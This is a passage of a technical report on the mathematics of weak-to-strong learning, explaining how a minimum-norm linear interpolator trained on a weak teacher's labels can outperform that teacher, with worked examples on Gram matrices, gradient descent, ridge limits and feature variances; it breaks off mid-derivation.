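# Minimum-norm interpolation in weak-to-strong learning: what a strong student learns from weak labels

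## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In weak-to-strong learning, a more capable model, the strong student, trains only on labels from a less capable model, the weak teacher. Researchers study it as a stand-in for supervising future AI systems, whose work they expect people will be unable to check fully. The student is sometimes more accurate than the teacher, even though it is trained only to match the teacher's labels. Much of the theory of this effect concerns the minimum-norm interpolator, a linear model that fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, with the smallest possible weights.

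### The two-stage procedure

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes the procedure in its simplest form. In the first stage, the teacher trains on n examples with true labels, which may contain some noise. It then predicts labels for m new inputs from the same source, and these predictions are the weak labels. In the second stage, the student trains only on those m inputs and their weak labels.

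The student has to be trained on inputs that were not in the teacher's training data. A teacher that fits its training data exactly would reproduce the true labels on the inputs it was trained on, so the student would learn from true labels instead of weak ones.

Weak labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is a class, such as "correct" or "incorrect". A soft label is a real-valued score, such as a 0.8 probability that the answer is correct, and it carries some information about how sure the teacher was.

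The gain is the teacher's expected error minus the student's, with both errors measured against the truth on new inputs. The expectation averages over the random draw of both training sets. A positive gain means the student is better, and a student that copies its teacher perfectly has a gain of zero. The gain does not depend on how well the student would have done with true labels.

### The experiment of 2023

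The question comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller models in the same family. The models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. In their results, "GPT-2-level" refers to capability. The models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and do not include GPT-2 itself.

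For the language tasks they split each dataset in half, fine-tuned the teacher on the first half with true labels, and took its class probabilities on the second half as soft weak labels for the student. They also fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on true labels. This third model, the strong ceiling, shows roughly what the student could have done with good supervision. From the three scores they computed the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes as

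$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with true labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its teacher.

A small side experiment on images illustrates how PGR is calculated. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. One student used features from DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. Trained on AlexNet's labels, it reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. It gained 7.6 percentage points out of a gap of 18.3, so its PGR was about 0.42. A student with a smaller DINO model gained only 4.1 points, but its ceiling was lower, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. A high PGR therefore does not necessarily mean a large gain, and the theoretical results later in the report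 are nearly all about the gain.

The main experiment covered three families of tasks:

- **Language benchmarks.** Burns and colleagues converted 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- **Chess puzzles.** The student had to predict the best first move and trained on the teacher's most likely moves. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student grew.
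- **Reward modelling.** The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, on data from the training of ChatGPT. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which reported performance "close to GPT-3.5-level" for a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher. On the language tasks, this result depended on an extra term in the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. With this term, the student recovered nearly 80% of the gap. For plain training on the weak labels, the paper's introduction gives a typical recovery of about half, but a later section reports a median of about 25% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

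Plain training also left some of the teacher's mistakes in the student. On all three families of tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the student agreed with the teacher on a large share of test inputs, often a noticeably larger share than the teacher got right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. Then at least 10% of the questions are ones that both got wrong. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did, which is odd if one thinks of capacity as the ability to fit whatever the labels contain. (The student's accuracy also sometimes fell as training went on, a matter for the later discussion of fine-tuned networks.)

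These results are for 2023 models and are now out of date. Burns and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2024, and others have since raised the PGR considerably, at least on some data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 follow-up at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used small open Qwen models as teacher and student on a set of chat preferences. They tuned four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, while AI agents searching for better methods reached 0.97. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was within the noise.

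The agents' methods do more than train on the weak labels. One looks for a "truth direction" in the student's internal representations and gives more weight to examples where that direction agrees with the teacher's label. Such methods may well be what works in practice, but they don't explain why a student trained only on the weak labels would beat its teacher.

### Linear prediction on fixed features

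The theory greatly simplifies the student by treating it as a linear model. It assumes that a pretrained network turns each input into a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and that these features stay fixed during training. The linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its output for features $x$ and weights $w$ is $w \cdot x$. For a yes-or-no question, the sign of the output is the answer.

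This simplification describes the DINO students exactly. Burns and colleagues also repeated part of their language experiment with every parameter of both models frozen except a new linear layer on top, and saw trends qualitatively similar to those of full fine-tuning.

What a linear model learns depends heavily on how the features vary. Take two features, each with mean 0 and variance 5, and suppose that they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 4. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

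$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs form a cloud in the plane that is long along one diagonal and thin along the other. They are easier to describe by their coordinates along these diagonals, which correspond to the sum and difference of the two features. These coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 9 along the sum diagonal and 1 along the difference diagonal.

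These diagonals are the feature directions. In general, a feature direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along it. With d features, there are d such directions at right angles to one another. The models in the theory often have a few high-variance directions and a great many low-variance ones. The low-variance directions together are called the tail.

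The variances also determine how much a mistake in the weights matters. Write $w_i$ and $w_i^*$ for the learned and the true weight along direction i, and $\lambda_i$ for the variance there. The expected squared error against the true output is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i \,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

In the example, a weight that is off by 1 along the sum direction adds 9 to the loss, and the same error along the difference direction adds 1.

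Classification error, the share of inputs on which a student gets the sign wrong, can rank two students in the opposite order from squared error. This is because classification error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while squared error also depends on its length. Suppose the true weights are 1 along the sum direction and 0 along the difference direction. Student A has weights (0.1, 0), so its outputs are ten times too small and its squared error is 7.29, but it gets every sign right. Student B has weights (1, 1) and a squared error of 1, but for Gaussian inputs it gets about 10% of the signs wrong.

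Lower squared error need not mean lower classification error, or vice versa, and the theorems differ in which they use. Zeinalpour and Najafi measure squared error and give the student soft labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, measure classification error and give the student hard labels, though they note that soft scores would change only constants in their results.

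The two papers also differ in what makes the student strong. Burns and colleagues had suggested that a pretrained student already represents the task well, so the weak labels need only draw out that knowledge. Wu and Sahai model a linear version of this idea, in which the direction that determines the true label stands out more from the others in the student's features than in the teacher's. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's simplest model, the teacher and student have the same features and learning rule, so "weak" and "strong" only name their roles.

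### Many students fit the same weak labels

In the same example with two feature directions, the true weights are (1, 0), and the teacher has learned (1, 1). The teacher's weight is correct for the first direction, the sum, but wrong for the second, the difference, which gives it a squared error of 1. The student gets a single weakly labelled input with coordinates (3, 1), one standard deviation out along each direction. The teacher's soft label for this input is 3 + 1 = 4.

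The student has one equation and two unknown weights. Any pair (a, b) with 3a + b = 4 fits the label exactly, and these pairs form a line. Three of these pairs appear here beside the true weights.

| Weights (sum, difference) | Output on the labelled input | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 25 |
| (1.2, 0.4) | 4 | 0.52 |

The truth does not fit the weak label, so a student that fits the label exactly cannot be perfect. It can still be better than its teacher, or far worse, and the label alone does not determine which. The last row is the shortest weight vector on the line, which the minimum-norm rule would choose. Here it roughly halves the teacher's error, but that is partly luck. Had the input been (3, −1), which is just as likely for Gaussian inputs, the same rule would have given (0.6, −0.2) and an error of 1.48.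 The student's average error over these two inputs is 1, the same as the teacher's. Whether the student does better on average over all possible inputs depends on the variances, the number of labels, and where the teacher's errors lie.

The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever the student has more features (d) than weakly labelled examples (m). Infinitely many weight vectors then fit all m labels. If the labels are soft and the student can express the teacher, the teacher's own weight vector is one of them. Hard labels change the details, since the student then fits values such as +1 and −1, which the teacher's outputs match only in sign. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model with soft labels, once m reaches d, only the teacher's weights fit the labels, so the gain is exactly zero.

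The theory mostly sets aside the case where a student beats its teacher because it can't represent the teacher's mistakes, which would be easy to explain. Wu and Sahai require that the student can reproduce the teacher in full, and they still find conditions under which the student succeeds while the teacher is close to guessing.

A student's ability to express its teacher does not determine whether it will improve on the teacher. In a synthetic test on science questions, Burns and colleagues let a linear teacher use only some of the student's features, so that the student could copy it exactly. The student barely improved on the teacher. When they replaced the weak labels with true labels flipped at random, at the same error rate, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. Unlike the random errors, the teacher's errors followed a pattern in the features that the student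 could learn.

More than one weight vector can fit the weak labels perfectly, so the learning rule determines which one the student learns. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero weights, converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

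## The minimum-norm interpolator and how gradient descent finds it

Stack the student's m weakly labelled inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, with m rows and d columns, and put the m weak labels in a column $y$. A weight vector $w$ fits every label exactly when $Xw = y$. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest such vector:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Xw = y,$$

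where $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Wu and Sahai train both of their models by this rule, so everything below holds for the teacher too, with n in place of m. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, define the rule for any norm. The Euclidean norm is a convenient case because the solution has an explicit formula, which most other norms lack.

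### The closed form

Every weight vector is the sum of two parts. One part lies in the row space of $X$, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. The other part, $v$, is at right angles to every training input. With one coefficient $a_j$ for each training input $x_j$, this reads

$$w = X^\top a + v = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j x_j + v .$$

The part $v$ has no effect on the training outputs, since $x_j \cdot v = 0$ for every j. Whether $w$ fits the labels therefore depends only on $a$, which has to satisfy

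$$XX^\top a = y .$$

The matrix $K = XX^\top$ is the Gram matrix. It has m rows and m columns, and its entry in row i and column j is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the inputs, and the others measure how much two inputs overlap. As long as no input is a weighted sum of the others, $K$ has an inverse and $a = K^{-1}y$ is the only solution. (This needs m to be at most d.)

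So all the interpolators have the same row-space part and differ only in $v$. The two parts are at right angles, so $\|w\|^2 = \|X^\top a\|^2 + \|v\|^2$. Any nonzero $v$ makes the vector longer and leaves the training fit as it was. The shortest interpolator has $v = 0$:

$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y .$$

In the earlier example with one input (3, 1) and the soft label 4, the Gram matrix is the single number 10. The coefficient is 4/10 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.4 × (3, 1) = (1.2, 0.4), as in the last row of the table. The teacher's weights (1, 1) are the sum of (1.2, 0.4), which is in the row space, and (−0.2, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the input. The row-space part accounts for 1.6 of the teacher's squared length of 2, and the perpendicular part accounts for 0.4.

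The same relation holds whenever a linear teacher gives soft labels to a student with the same features. The student's weight vector is the projection of the teacher's onto the span of the m inputs, so it is never longer than the teacher's. Removing the rest of the teacher's vector helps only if that part held more of the teacher's errors than of the truth.

With more than one example, the inverse of the Gram matrix corrects for overlap between inputs. Take two inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which share their first feature. If both labels are 1, the coefficients are 1/3 each and the weights are (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), with the largest on the shared feature. If the labels are 1 and −1, the coefficients are 1 and −1 and the weights are (0, 1, −1), so the student separates the inputs using only the features they don't share. The squared length of the weight vector, which in general equals $y^\top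 K^{-1} y$, rises from 2/3 to 2. Similarly, if an input resembles correctly labelled ones but has a wrong label, the student can fit that label only with a longer weight vector, and largely through features peculiar to that input.

When m exceeds d, an exact fit usually doesn't exist, so *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) defines the estimator more broadly, as the shortest weight vector that minimises the squared error on the training data. When an exact fit exists, this is the minimum-norm interpolator. When the d columns of $X$ are linearly independent, it is the ordinary least squares solution, which is unique.

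### Gradient descent from zero

Gradient descent on the squared loss $\tfrac12\|Xw - y\|^2$ reaches the same vector without any reference to length. Let $r_k = y - Xw_k$ be the residuals after k steps, that is, what is still missing from the outputs. With a step size $\eta$, each step is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta X^\top r_k .$$

The proof first shows that gradient descent started from zero keeps the weights in the row space of $X$. Each update $\eta X^\top r_k$ is a linear combination of the training inputs, with coefficients proportional to the residuals, so it lies in the row space. Every weight vector therefore has the form $w_k = X^\top a_k$, with no component orthogonal to the inputs.

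The residuals also shrink to zero. Multiplying the update by $X$ and subtracting the result from $y$ gives

$$r_{k+1} = (I - \eta K)\, r_k .$$

Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, each step multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta\sigma$. All the eigenvalues are positive because $K$ has an inverse. If $\eta$ is smaller than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, and the residual shrinks to zero along every eigenvector. It shrinks slowly where $\sigma$ is small, which matters if training stops early.

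These two facts determine the limit. Since $w_k = X^\top a_k$, the training outputs are $Ka_k = y - r_k$, so $a_k = K^{-1}(y - r_k)$. As the residuals vanish, $a_k$ tends to $K^{-1}y$ and the weights tend to $X^\top K^{-1} y$, the minimum-norm interpolator. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* gives a shorter version of the proof. It assumes that gradient descent converges to some least-squares solution, then notes that only one such solution lies in the row space.

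With the single training input (3, 1), label 4 and a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent halves the residual. The weights start at (0, 0) and move to (0.6, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3) and (1.05, 0.35), while the output on the training input rises from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5. Each weight vector is a multiple of the input, and the weights approach (1.2, 0.4).

Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, also changes the weights only by adding multiples of the inputs. Belkin (2021) notes in *Fit without fear* that stochastic gradient descent also converges to the minimum-norm interpolator when the model has more parameters than examples, even at a fixed step size. With fewer parameters than examples and noise that the model can't fit, the weights keep fluctuating around the solution if the step size is fixed.

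Gradient descent can converge to a different interpolator if it doesn't start from zero. The starting weights $w_0$ are the sum of a part in the row space and a part $v_0$ orthogonal to all the inputs. The updates don't change $v_0$, so gradient descent converges to $\hat w + v_0$. This is the interpolator closest to $w_0$, and it is the minimum-norm one only if $v_0$ is zero. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) treats the same question for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

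The leftover part can greatly increase the error. Suppose that training in the example starts from (−1, 3), which is at right angles to the input. Its output on the input is 0, so it has the same training loss as the zero vector, and gradient descent adds the same (1.2, 0.4) as before. The result, (0.2, 3.4), fits the label exactly, but its expected squared error is about 17.3 instead of 0.52. A start from (6, 2) still leads to (1.2, 0.4), even though it is far from zero, because (6, 2) is a multiple of the input.

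A new linear layer on frozen features can start at zero, but fine-tuning a whole network starts from its pretrained weights. If the network behaves nearly linearly during training, the relevant quantity is then the distance from those weights rather than the length of the weight vector. A later section covers how well this describes real networks. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) survey simple settings where gradient methods provably lead to minimum-norm solutions. They only conjecture that something similar accounts for the success of deep learning in general.

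### The limit of ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on length to the training objective. It minimises

$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \mu \|w\|^2,$$

where $\mu > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives $\mu w = X^\top (y - Xw)$. The ridge solution is therefore also a weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients $a = (y - Xw)/\mu$. Substituting $Xw = Ka$ gives $(K + \mu I)a = y$, and so

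$$w_\mu = X^\top (K + \mu I)^{-1} y .$$

As $\mu$ goes to zero, this becomes the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, which is why statisticians also call it the "ridgeless" estimator.

For the single input (3, 1) with label 4, the ridge student's output on that input is 40/(10 + μ). A penalty of 10 gives 2, a penalty of 1 gives about 3.64, and a penalty of 0.1 gives about 3.96. With no penalty, the objective has infinitely many minimisers, including (0, 4). With any positive penalty, however small, the minimiser is unique, and it approaches the shortest of these as the penalty shrinks to zero.

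(The ridge solution with a penalty of 10 is (0.6, 0.2), which is also where gradient descent stood after its first step. With a single example the two always trace the same path, but with several they generally don't. A later section compares them.)

Statisticians traditionally kept the penalty well above zero when the labels were noisy. Belkin points out that they mostly overlooked the interpolator in that case, and he cites a popular textbook that warns against models with zero training error. Weak labels are noisy in this sense, so it is far from obvious that taking the penalty to zero is sensible. Whether it is depends on the variances of the features.

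### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss instead of squared loss. For a hard label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, the logistic loss on example i is $\log(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i})$. This loss shrinks as the output $w \cdot x_i$ moves further onto the correct side of zero, but it is always positive. So when some weight vector gets the sign of every training label right, gradient descent increases the norm of the weights without limit, and only their direction converges.

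That direction belongs to the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for the closely related exponential loss. The maximum-margin classifier solves

$$\min_w \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i .$$

For labels of ±1, the minimum-norm interpolator solves the same problem as the maximum-margin classifier, but with "= 1" in place of "≥ 1" in the constraints. The maximum-margin classifier may output 5 on an easy example where the interpolator must output exactly 1.

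For the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labelled +1, the maximum-margin weights are (1, 0), which give outputs of 1 and 2. The interpolator's weights are (1, −1). The negative weight on the second feature serves only to reduce the output on the second input from 2 to 1.

The support vectors of the maximum-margin classifier are the examples on which its output is exactly 1 or −1, matching the label. If every example is a support vector, the inequalities all hold as equalities, and the two classifiers are the same. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) show in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that this happens if and only if each of the interpolator's coefficients $a = K^{-1}y$ has the same sign as its label, that is, $y_i a_i > 0$ for all i. The signs matter because the maximum-margin classifier can only add positively labelled inputs and subtract negatively labelled ones,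 whereas the interpolator can add or subtract any input. In the example the coefficients are 3 and −1, and the second input does not meet this condition.

An equivalent condition uses the interpolator trained on all examples but one. The two classifiers coincide if and only if, for every choice of left-out example, this interpolator's output on the missing input, multiplied by the missing label, is below 1. If the product is 1 or more, the maximum-margin classifier doesn't need that example, but the interpolator trained on all the data must still fit its label exactly.

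In high dimensions this seldom happens, because random inputs are then nearly at right angles to one another, and training on the others gives only a small output on the one left out. A rough calculation shows how many features it takes. Suppose that all d features are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and that the labels are unrelated to the inputs. The left-out output is then approximately Gaussian with variance m/d, and the largest of m such values is about $\sqrt{2 \log m \cdot m/d}$. This is below 1 when

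$$d > 2m \log m .$$

With 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 13,800 features. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that it is sharp for such inputs as m grows. In simulations with six feature distributions, the change came at the same place each time. They fix the labels in advance, but note that the results extend to labels given by the sign of a fixed linear function, as a linear teacher's hard labels are.

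Below the threshold, the exact equivalence typically fails because of a few examples. Hsu and colleagues quote an asymptotic formula from earlier statistical physics work by Buhot and Gordon. By this formula, about 99.8% of examples are support vectors when d is ten times m, so about two in 1,000 examples are not.

If the variances differ, the number of features says little. Hsu and colleagues use two effective dimensions in its place:

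$$d_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\max_i \lambda_i}.$$

Both $d_2$ and $d_\infty$ equal d when all the variances are the same, and both fall when a few directions dominate. For the variances 9 and 1 of the earlier example, they are about 1.2 and 1.1. For independent features whose distributions have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, every example is a support vector with probability close to 1 if $d_2$ is much larger than m and $d_\infty$ is much larger than $m \log m$. Hsu and colleagues also compare two choices of variances for 32 examples, with the same number of sine and cosine features (more than 32,000) in each case. With the first choice, $d_2$ was about 108 and $d_\infty$ about 22, and all 32 examples were support vectors. With the second, $d_2$ was about 3.2 and $d_\infty$ about 2.2, and only 18 examples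 were support vectors.

Some results about the interpolator therefore also hold for a student trained on weak labels with logistic loss. In the setting of Wu and Sahai's main theorem, $d_\infty$ grows faster than m by a power of n, which meets the condition. Hsu and colleagues allow each label to depend on its own input in any way, which covers hard labels from a teacher that has finished training. Neither paper draws the conclusion, but it seems to follow that Wu and Sahai's strong student is, with high probability, also the maximum-margin classifier for its weak labels.

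Soft labels are simpler. Suppose the student trains with logistic loss on teacher probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the kind of label Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks. If the student can fit them all, the loss is minimized at finite weights, where the student's probability equals the teacher's on every training input. The gradient is still a weighted sum of inputs, so the squared-loss argument still applies. Gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size, converges to the minimum-norm interpolator of the teacher's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A soft label of 0.8 becomes a target of log 4, or about 1.39.

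### Dependence on feature scale

The length of a weight vector depends on the units of the features, and so does the solution that the minimum-norm rule selects. Suppose a student has two features and one training input. In standardised units, where each feature has variance 1, the input is (1, 1) and its label is 1. This example doesn't determine which feature the label comes from.

If the features actually have variances 4 and 1, the input in their own units is (2, 1). The Gram matrix is the number 5, and the weights are (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2). The first feature contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the prediction, and the second contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Other variances give other shares:

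| Variances | Input | Weights | Contributions to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 and 0.8 |

In this example each feature's share of the prediction equals its share of the total variance. Let $v_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}\, w_i$ be the weight that feature i would have in standardised units. The squared length that the rule minimises is then

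$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

so a given effect on the prediction adds less to the length if it comes through a high-variance feature. With variances 4 and 1, the contributions 0.8 and 0.2 give a squared length of 0.64/4 + 0.04 = 0.2, while an even split would give 0.3125.

Unlike stretching the features, rotating them changes neither the lengths nor the outputs, so we can always work in the coordinates of the feature directions, as the theorems on weak labels do. The bias also comes from the choice of parameters. Gradient descent on the square roots of the weights, from a small positive start, approaches the nonnegative interpolator with the smallest sum of weights. For the input (2, 1), that interpolator is (0.5, 0), so the whole prediction comes from the first feature.

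*Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (Li, 2021) studies norms that weight each feature separately, as in the sum above, and treats each set of weights as a different learning algorithm. Under the paper's conditions, the interpolator converges to a fixed function as the number of features grows. That function is close to the true function if the true function has a small norm under the chosen weights and the training inputs are dense enough. Otherwise, extra features may well increase the error.

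Two students whose features differ only in scale can therefore learn different predictors from the same weak labels, even though both can express the same set of predictors. If the truth lies along the first feature in the table and the teacher's error lies along the second, the student with variances 4 and 1 gets four-fifths of its prediction from the truth, while the student with variances 1 and 4 gets four-fifths from the error.

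## Which feature directions the interpolator learns

In the last example, with a single training input, each feature's share of the prediction equaled its share of the total variance. With m inputs, a high-variance direction has a larger share, which depends on how m times its variance compares with the total variance of the tail. A student can therefore learn a few high-variance directions almost completely from 100 weak labels while learning almost nothing about any single direction in the tail.

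### The output along one direction

Let $z_i$ be the column of the m labelled inputs' coordinates along direction i, each divided by the standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. In the coordinates of the feature directions, column i of $X$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\, z_i$. The formula $\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y$ then gives the student the weight $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\, z_i^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$ along direction i. On a new input one standard deviation out along that direction, this weight contributes

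$$v_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\hat w_i = \lambda_i\, z_i^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

to the output.

Read from right to left, the formula first applies the inverse Gram matrix to the labels $y$, which gives the coefficients $a$, one for each labelled input. The product $z_i^\top a$ is large if the coefficients tend to be positive for inputs on one side of zero along direction i and negative for inputs on the other. The factor $\lambda_i$ appears because $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ enters twice, once through the labelled inputs, whose weighted sum gives the student's weights, and once through the new input. For the same coefficients and the same $z_i$, a direction with a thousandth of the variance contributes a thousandth as much to the output.

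The variance also enters through the Gram matrix, which is a sum over all the directions:

$$XX^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i\, z_i z_i^\top .$$

A larger $\lambda_i$ makes the Gram matrix larger along $z_i$, so its inverse is smaller there. Once direction i dominates the Gram matrix along $z_i$, the smaller inverse nearly cancels the larger $\lambda_i$, and increasing the variance further barely changes the output. Before that point, the output depends mainly on the other directions, above all the tail.

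### The tail's part of the Gram matrix

The tail contributes $T = \sum_{\text{tail}} \lambda_i z_i z_i^\top$ to the Gram matrix. The diagonal entry for input j is the sum of $\lambda_i z_{ij}^2$ over the tail. Each square averages 1, so with many directions this sum is close to

$$\kappa = \sum_{\text{tail}} \lambda_i .$$

The entry for two different inputs j and k is the sum of $\lambda_i z_{ij} z_{ik}$ over i. These terms are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel. For Gaussian inputs, the off-diagonal entries have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum \lambda_i^2}$, while the diagonal entries have mean κ and a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

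If the tail has 10,000 directions, each with variance 0.001, then κ = 10 and $\sum\lambda_i^2 = 0.01$. The diagonal entries of $T$ are about 10 ± 0.14, and the others are about 0 ± 0.1. Within the tail, all the inputs have nearly the same length and any two are nearly at right angles, so $T$ is close to $\kappa I$.

The off-diagonal entries of $T$ are small, but there are so many that together they can still spread out its eigenvalues. With 100 inputs, the eigenvalues lie between about 8.1 and 12.1, by the standard formula for large Gaussian matrices. This relative spread of about 20% either way is roughly $2\sqrt{m/d_2}$, where $d_2$ is the effective dimension from the previous section, computed for the tail alone (here 10,000). The deviations mostly average out in the calculations below. The diagonal entries of $T^{-1}$, for example, average 0.101, and the approximation gives 0.1.

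$T$ can be far from $\kappa I$ even when the variances add up to $\kappa$. Fifty directions of variance 0.2 also add up to 10, but with 100 inputs they give a matrix $T$ of rank 50, so half its eigenvalues are zero rather than 10. Wu and Sahai use a sufficient condition from Bartlett and others. If the other effective dimension, $d_\infty$, grows faster than the number of inputs, all the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix approach the total variance. For the tail in the example, $d_\infty$ is 10,000, a hundred times the number of inputs.

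### The share a direction retains

Suppose that one direction has a high variance λ, that the rest of the features form such a tail, and that the labels follow the high-variance direction exactly, so $y = z$. The Gram matrix is approximately $\lambda zz^\top + \kappa I$. Since $z^\top z$ is close to m,

$$(\lambda zz^\top + \kappa I)\,z \approx (m\lambda + \kappa)\,z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (XX^\top)^{-1} z \approx \frac{z}{m\lambda + \kappa}.$$

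Inserting this into the formula for $v_i$ gives

$$v \approx \lambda\, z^\top \frac{z}{m\lambda + \kappa} \approx \frac{m\lambda}{m\lambda + \kappa}.$$

The labels have a weight of 1 along this direction (in standardised units), so this is the share of the weight that the student retains. The share is one half when $m\lambda = \kappa$. With $\kappa = 10$ and $m = 100$ labels, the student retains 100/110, or about 0.91, of the weight along a direction of variance 1, half along a direction of variance 0.1, and about 0.01 along a tail direction of variance 0.001.

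The formula also holds approximately for each of several high-variance directions, as long as there are far fewer of them than labels. Their coordinate columns are then nearly orthogonal, so each direction barely affects what the student learns along the others.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) derive an exact version in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. If $R$ is the Gram matrix of all the other directions, the retained share is $q/(1+q)$, where $q = \lambda z^\top R^{-1} z$. When $R$ is close to $\kappa I$, $q$ is close to $m\lambda/\kappa$, which gives the formula above. They also prove upper and lower bounds on the share, up to constant factors, for Gaussian features with general variances.

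Sine and cosine features on evenly spaced inputs, which *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) uses, also show where the formula comes from. Some of these features take the same values at every training input (engineers call them aliases), so they fit the labels equally well. The interpolator divides the signal among the aliases in proportion to their variances. With 100 inputs and 10,000 tail features, a feature of variance 1 has about 100 aliases in the tail, with a total variance of 0.1. Its share of the signal is 1/1.1, or 0.91, the same as for the Gaussian inputs.

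Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that for Gaussian inputs the average retained shares of all d directions add up to exactly m. A direction with more variance never has a smaller share than one with less, and every share lies strictly between 0 and 1. So the student partly learns every direction, rather than learning only the top m. In the example, the high-variance direction retains 0.91 and the 10,000 tail directions retain about 0.0099 each. These shares add up to 99.9, close to the required 100, and nearly all of that total comes from the tail.

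When the variances fall off gradually, there is no obvious cutoff between the tail and the rest. The share is then $\lambda/(\lambda + \tau)$, where $\tau$ replaces $\kappa/m$ and is set so that the shares add up to $m$.

### The tail as an implicit ridge

Let $X_h$ be the part of $X$ that holds the high-variance directions. The student's weights along them are

$$X_h^\top (X_h X_h^\top + T)^{-1} y \;\approx\; X_h^\top (X_h X_h^\top + \kappa I)^{-1} y .$$

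This is the ridge solution of the previous section with penalty μ = κ. Along the high-variance directions, the interpolator therefore learns roughly what ridge regression would learn from those features alone. The penalty κ is called the implicit ridge because the training objective does not contain it. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* describes a similar effect in a model with noisy features, where the noise acts as an extra ridge term.

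The interpolator uses the tail to fit the part of each label that a ridge student with only the high-variance features would leave unfitted. In the example with labels $y = z$, the coefficients are $a = z/110$. On labelled input $j$, the high-variance direction contributes $0.91\,z_j$ and the tail contributes $\kappa a_j = 0.09\,z_j$, which add up to the label.

On a new input the tail contributes very little. Its output there has a standard deviation of

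$$\frac{\sqrt{m \sum_{\text{tail}} \lambda_i^2}}{m\lambda + \kappa} = \frac{1}{110} \approx 0.009,$$

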